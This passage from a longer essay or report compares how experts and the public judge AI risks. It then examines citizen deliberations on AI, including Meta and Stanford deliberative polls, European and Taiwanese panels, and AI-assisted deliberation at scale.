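| **supervises our private life** | Experts | 61 | 65 | −4 | −67 |
| | Public | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| **destroys humanity** | Experts | −76 | 31 | −76 | −81 |
| | Public | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |

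The public and the experts gave the loss of many jobs almost the same risk rating, and the experts considered it somewhat more likely. The two groups disagreed about whether it would be bad, and a better forecast of job losses would not settle that. The experts also rated the risk to their own careers lower, at −13 compared with the public's 15. The disagreement over self-driving cars was largely about safety, so accident records could help resolve it.

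The ratings for the destruction of humanity are harder to trust. The public rated it as less bad than AI supervising private life, a view few people would hold on reflection. Careless answers could be one reason, since they pull an average towards the middle. Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as quick emotional reactions rather than considered judgements. Only about 25 of the experts rated each statement, so small differences between the experts' ratings mean little.

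The study partly supports both sides of the dispute about public judgement. Perceived usefulness had about three times as much influence as perceived risk on the experts' overall verdicts, but only about twice as much on the public's. That could reflect a real difference in values, as Slovic would expect. But members of the public who thought AI risky were also much more likely than the experts to think it useless. Psychologists have found that people told that an unfamiliar technology is dangerous tend to infer that it has few benefits. This pattern in the public's answers looks more like the kind of error Sunstein has in mind, because a dangerous technology can be very useful.

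### Who counts as an expert, and who is informed

Both AI studies compare the public with an unusual group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote to 8,000 researchers and offered $50 for a ten-minute survey, but only about 1.5% completed it. Fewer than half of Brauner and colleagues' academics described themselves as experts or recognised authorities on AI. Men made up 84% of the first expert group and 78% of the second, but only about half of each public sample. In surveys, women tend to rate technological dangers higher than men do, so part of the gap between the experts and the public may be due to gender rather than knowledge of AI.

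The experts' knowledge also covers only some of the questions, since many of the 18 harms in the American survey depend on how employers, terrorists or governments behave.

Being better informed may not make people less afraid of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and others in which people more familiar with technology were more trusting. A single survey can't separate the effect of information from existing differences between people who seek it out and people who don't. To do that, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they studied the subject.

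### Asking how much risk is acceptable

A regulator cannot tell from a high risk rating where to set a limit. Pollsters could ask people for their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept, but the answers would be difficult to use. Many people would probably say zero. If 60 out of 100 said zero, 39 said 1% and one said 50%, the median would be zero and the average about 0.9%. A limit set at the median would rule out any system with any chance of causing extinction. If the regulator used the average instead, one person's answer would account for more than half of it.

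A question that asked people to weigh a benefit against a risk would be more informative. Pollsters could describe an AI system that would bring a new medicine five years sooner but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, and ask whether people would rather wait. They could then vary the delay and the probability to find where people change their minds. They would have to check that respondents had taken in the numbers, which people in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's arsenic experiment seemed to ignore. If respondents gave the same answer at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the poll would show that they disliked the danger but not how much of it they would accept.

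## Trials of citizen deliberation about AI

Surveys mostly record what people think about AI before they have studied it. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have brought ordinary people together to learn about AI, discuss it and then give their views. Some organisers questioned the same people before and afterwards, so they can tell whether opinions changed.

### How a deliberative poll works

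In October 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, convened 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how AI chatbots should treat their users. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the forum as a deliberative poll, which surveys participants before and after they discuss an issue. A polling firm first surveyed about 16,000 people, then invited about 4,000 of those who expressed interest (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

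Over one weekend, the participants discussed 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each, in small groups by video. They also put questions to experts with competing views. The proposals covered questions such as whether a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot, and whether people should be allowed to use one for a romantic relationship. A control group of another 1,108 people took both surveys without deliberating, to help the researchers separate the effect of the forum from that of anything else that happened between the surveys.

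Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative of their countries, and they weighted the results to match each population's age, gender and education. The sample may still have been unrepresentative. Only about 9% of the people in the first survey took part in the forum. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the forum attracted people with an interest in AI, a bias that weighting by age or education would not correct.

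The control group has a related weakness. About 74% of the people assigned to it completed the second survey, but only 39% of those invited to the forum took part. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from people who only fill in another survey.

### Whether participants understood the material

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence gave a much smaller group more time. Its organiser, the political scientist Baobao Zhang, recruited 40 adults at random in 2023. They met by video over eight days, heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and discussed systems that use people's browsing histories, health records, faces and administrative data. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that nearly all the participants said at the end that they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does.

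This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people can feel able to explain something and still get it wrong. A better test would be to ask participants before and after the assembly why a face recognition system might make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and mark their answers.

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, offers somewhat better evidence. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research centre that houses the Lab, reports that participants came to understand some facts better but still found the more technical points difficult, including hallucination, where an AI system produces false or nonsensical statements.

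Hallucination matters to many decisions about AI. For example, someone who does not know that an agent can invent facts will struggle to judge whether it should manage a patient's medicines. The result suggests that organisers should check whether citizens have learned this and return to the subject if they have not, though it does not show that citizens are unable to learn it.

Neither trial tested the knowledge needed to make a decision about a dangerous model. The people making that decision would need to know, for example, that a model's score on a hacking test alone is not enough to predict how many people criminals will harm with the model. Many of the American assembly's conclusions did not depend on such technical details. Most of its members wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed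 that a violation of people's rights is a serious harm even if the system is "technically correct".

### How opinions changed

In Meta's 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries.

| Country | Rise in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spain** | 8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| **Germany** | 4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| **United States** | 4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
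| **Brazil** | 4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

These changes are modest. Among the 393 American participants, a rise of 4.6 points means about 18 more people with a positive view. Views of the technology improved overall even as participants became more aware of one of its faults. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

The 2024 forum also made participants in several countries more positive about AI. However, a claim similar to one that had gained support in all four countries in 2023, that chatbots would make people less lonely, lost support in 2024. It is hard to say why, because the two forums involved different countries and different kinds of AI.

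Deliberation also seems to have brought some participants' views closer together. In 2023, people who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than those who had, but both groups' views shifted and the gap usually narrowed. In Kahan's experiment on gun control, by contrast, people's politics affected how well they read the evidence. Chatbot use is not a political identity, though, so the 2023 result might not hold for a subject that already divides political parties.

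The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held another deliberative poll in November 2025, this time with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get the user's approval before completing an action.

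These results give some support to the view that better information makes people less afraid of AI. They do not show that this holds for the most serious dangers, because the forums dealt mostly with how AI products should treat their users. Learning what a chatbot can do may make someone more comfortable with it, but learning how criminals could use it to attack a hospital may not.

### Who chooses the question

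Organisers can influence a result before anyone begins to deliberate. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI, asked 1,000 Americans to rank statements about what would make AI safe for the public. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. This was closer to a poll than to deliberation, although six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI.

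The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Statements about oversight, public understanding and governance ranked highest on average, above those about misuse, job losses or AI systems taking over. The top statement was that people should understand AI fully and should not rely too much on something they do not understand.

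A general remedy can rank above every specific risk even when every voter has a specific risk in mind, so this ranking does not show that people were unconcerned about particular dangers. For example, a voter who fears fraud and another who fears biological weapons might each rank the other's fear low, but both could vote for better oversight because it would help with either.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements. They also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, including one that said humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. A participant who wanted to stop AI development altogether could not register that view. However, the organisers wanted results that could guide real decisions, and they published their reasons for removing statements. Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements, so the organisers' wording did not determine the top of the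 list.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. It accepted that the danger of relying too much on AI needed more thorough evaluation, and it listed related work already under way. It did not commit to a particular test or limit.

Companies that pay for a forum can also keep its agenda close to their own interests. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives that forum's two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that people will use agents, and neither covers harm to non-users, such as a small clinic harmed by a criminal's use of an agent.

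### Consultation or public relations

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultations that make an organisation look democratic without giving anyone influence over it. The 2025 forum is open to this charge because Meta's account of it lists what participants wanted but doesn't identify any product or policy that Meta changed as a result. The forum may still have had an effect, since companies often change products without explaining why.

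A company could make the charge easier to test by publishing, before a forum, what it already planned to do about each proposal. Afterwards, it could publish what it had changed and why it had rejected any proposals. If it had always intended to tell users that they were talking to a bot, for example, a large majority in favour would not have changed its plans.

Governments face the same suspicion. Between September and November 2026, the European Commission brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries for three weekends on how to strengthen democracy. AI was one of many topics, alongside social media, education, inequality and preparation for crises. Interpreters let people speak in their own languages, and ideas also came from more than 500 local events. The Brussels Times reports that the panel delivered 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would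 inform its work and build on its European Democracy Shield. The Commission had presented that initiative a year earlier, so the citizens were adding to a policy it had already outlined.

The Commission is not obliged to adopt the recommendations. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* notes that handing them over does not by itself create new rules. The panel finished too recently for anyone to know how much influence it will have.

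An earlier Commission panel, on preparing for crises, shows how a convener can limit discussion of a major subject. It met during Russia's war in Ukraine, yet participants said little about war. According to The Brussels Times' *'An eye-opener'*, one of the panel's expert advisers suggested that war was perhaps "out of scope" to keep it from dominating the discussion. Limiting the scope in this way is reasonable, but it means that the resulting priorities are not entirely the citizens' own.

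Timing can limit influence too. From February to April 2024, a panel of 60 Belgians drawn by lot drafted and approved a statement about AI for Belgian and European decision-makers. Missions Publiques (2024), a consultancy that runs citizens' panels, published it. Comments from individual members went into the text or an appendix, which helped protect minority views. But the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act in March, before the panel finished, so the statement could have little influence on the EU's main law on AI.

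Organisers answer the charge of public relations by pointing to outside review of their briefing materials. Stanford used an outside committee to vet its 2023 materials. In 2025, academics and civil society groups checked the materials for balance, and some also served as experts. These precautions make it harder for a company to slip its own arguments into the briefing, but they do not stop it from choosing a question that suits it.

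Some organisers also accept part of the criticism. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), a director of the Stanford lab, writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage deliberation. Zhang wants public research bodies to pay for assemblies and for academics to evaluate them, to keep them independent of companies. Public money would remove one conflict of interest, but a public convener can also set a narrow agenda, as happened with the European panels.

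Organisers wrote most of the accounts of these trials, a weakness that independent evaluation would also help to address. The independent evaluators of GM Nation? reported that its participants did not represent the public, a finding that few organisers would want to publish about their own event.

### Whether any trial set a limit on risk

None of these trials is known to have set or changed a risk acceptance criterion. Participants said which safeguards they wanted, which uses made them uneasy and who should be held responsible for harm, but they did not decide what probability of a serious accident would be too high or which test result should stop a release.

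The organisers asked about other things, so this is not evidence that citizens cannot set such a limit. Meta's 38 proposals in 2023 were about how chatbots behave towards users, and the European panel had to cover all of democratic life in three weekends.

One Stanford trial did concern a law, Colorado's AI Act, which regulates software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the Act in October 2025. They considered consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies involved. These duties affect how much harm a company must try to prevent, but the subject was still very different from the release of a model that could help criminals attack hospitals. The Colorado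 group was also small. Even a random sample of 52 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a result near 50%.

Taiwan may have come closer to setting a limit. Tang, the former digital minister, says the government now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk, after earlier ones on information integrity and on AI in the public sector. The assemblies include people whom that kind of AI has harmed, and the participants together draw up the "social licence" for such systems to enter Taiwan. If a company had to meet its terms before it could operate, they would work much like an acceptance criterion.

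Tang's description is too general to establish this, because it does not give the number of participants, the time they spent or an example of a system that an assembly kept out. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* independently supports part of the account, as it lists a Taiwanese deliberative poll on using AI to improve the integrity of information.

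A panel of people harmed by AI would differ from a randomly selected one. Victims of AI-assisted fraud know how the fraud works and what it cost them, knowledge that a random sample of 100 people might lack. But a panel of only victims would leave out people who benefit from the same technology, and might accept less risk than the general population would. Organisers could have victims give evidence to a randomly selected panel, which would then decide.

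The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the organisation's evaluations of AI models influenced companies' safety decisions and release planning in 2025. If this is right, public input may already affect some releases. However, this is the organisation's own assessment of its work, and a company can consider an evaluation and still set the limit itself.

The Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign for community assemblies linked to international talks, has no results to judge yet. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September, it was still inviting people to help design a toolkit for the assemblies. A link to the UN would give citizens a larger audience than most of these trials had. But the forum cannot order a company to hold back a model, so a government would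 still have to enforce any limit that citizens proposed there.

A trial could ask people directly how much risk they would accept. Suppose experts estimate that a new hacking model would help defenders prevent ten clinic closures a year but help criminals cause two. Organisers could ask an assembly whether it would allow the release, then raise the number of closures caused until most members refused. Members could question the experts about both estimates and hear from clinics about how closures affect patients. If most members first refused at six closures, a regulator would have a provisional limit and the reasons for it. The regulator would still have to check how much the limit depended on the example and whether another assembly would set a similar one.

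### Deliberation with tens of thousands of people

Most of these trials involved between 40 and 1,600 people. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) claims that AI makes high-quality, structured dialogue possible among tens of thousands. Traditional assemblies cannot grow that large, partly because each small group needs a moderator.

Software can already do some of the moderating. On Stanford's platform, it assigns speaking turns, encourages quiet participants, intervenes when someone is rude and moves the group through its agenda. If Meta's 1,545 participants had met in groups of ten, they would have needed about 155 human moderators. A larger Meta forum, on virtual worlds, involved more than 6,300 people in 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Thousands of people can therefore deliberate, at least in many separate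 small discussions.

With random sampling, increasing the number of participants from 500 to 10,000 would cut the margin of error on an evenly divided question from about 4.4 percentage points to one. A minority making up 1% of the population would have about 100 members in the sample instead of five, enough for organisers to notice if its views differed from everyone else's.

Giving everyone access to the experts would be harder. Ten thousand people split into groups of ten would form 1,000 groups. If each group sent in one question and the experts had time for 20, they would answer 2% of them. In a forum of 400 people, they could answer half. AI could combine similar questions, but the grouping would then depend on the software. A farmer's question about who pays after a cyberattack might be lost when merged with a general one about cybersecurity.

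Some of Weinberg's evidence concerns public comment rather than deliberation. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a land-use dispute. This was useful because officials would otherwise have struggled to read them all carefully. But people who submit a comment and never hear anyone answer it have not deliberated, even if AI summarises their comments well.

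Weinberg also acknowledges that automated summaries tend to lose unusual views and overstate agreement. In one hypothetical case, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan describe its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these comments into a general category about the community or leave them out. It could describe most of the responses accurately and still omit the group with the most to lose.

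Other tools do more than summarise. Siu considers Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine promising. It uses language models to draft statements that people with different opinions might all accept, and participants then rate and criticise the drafts. In DeepMind's experiments, people tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But the participants responded to the machine's drafts instead of talking to one another, so someone could endorse a compromise without hearing an opponent's reasons. This might be good enough for choosing the wording of a recommendation, but it would be a poor substitute for discussion if the members of a group did not yet understand what they disagreed about.

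Weinberg suggests that organisers show participants how the software classified their contributions and let them correct mistakes. Independent testers should also check that the software's summaries preserve minority views as well as human-written ones do. These checks would make large consultations more trustworthy, but the time and staff they require would offset some of the savings from automation. Many public bodies also lack staff with the technical knowledge to do the checks, so they depend on the companies that sell the software.
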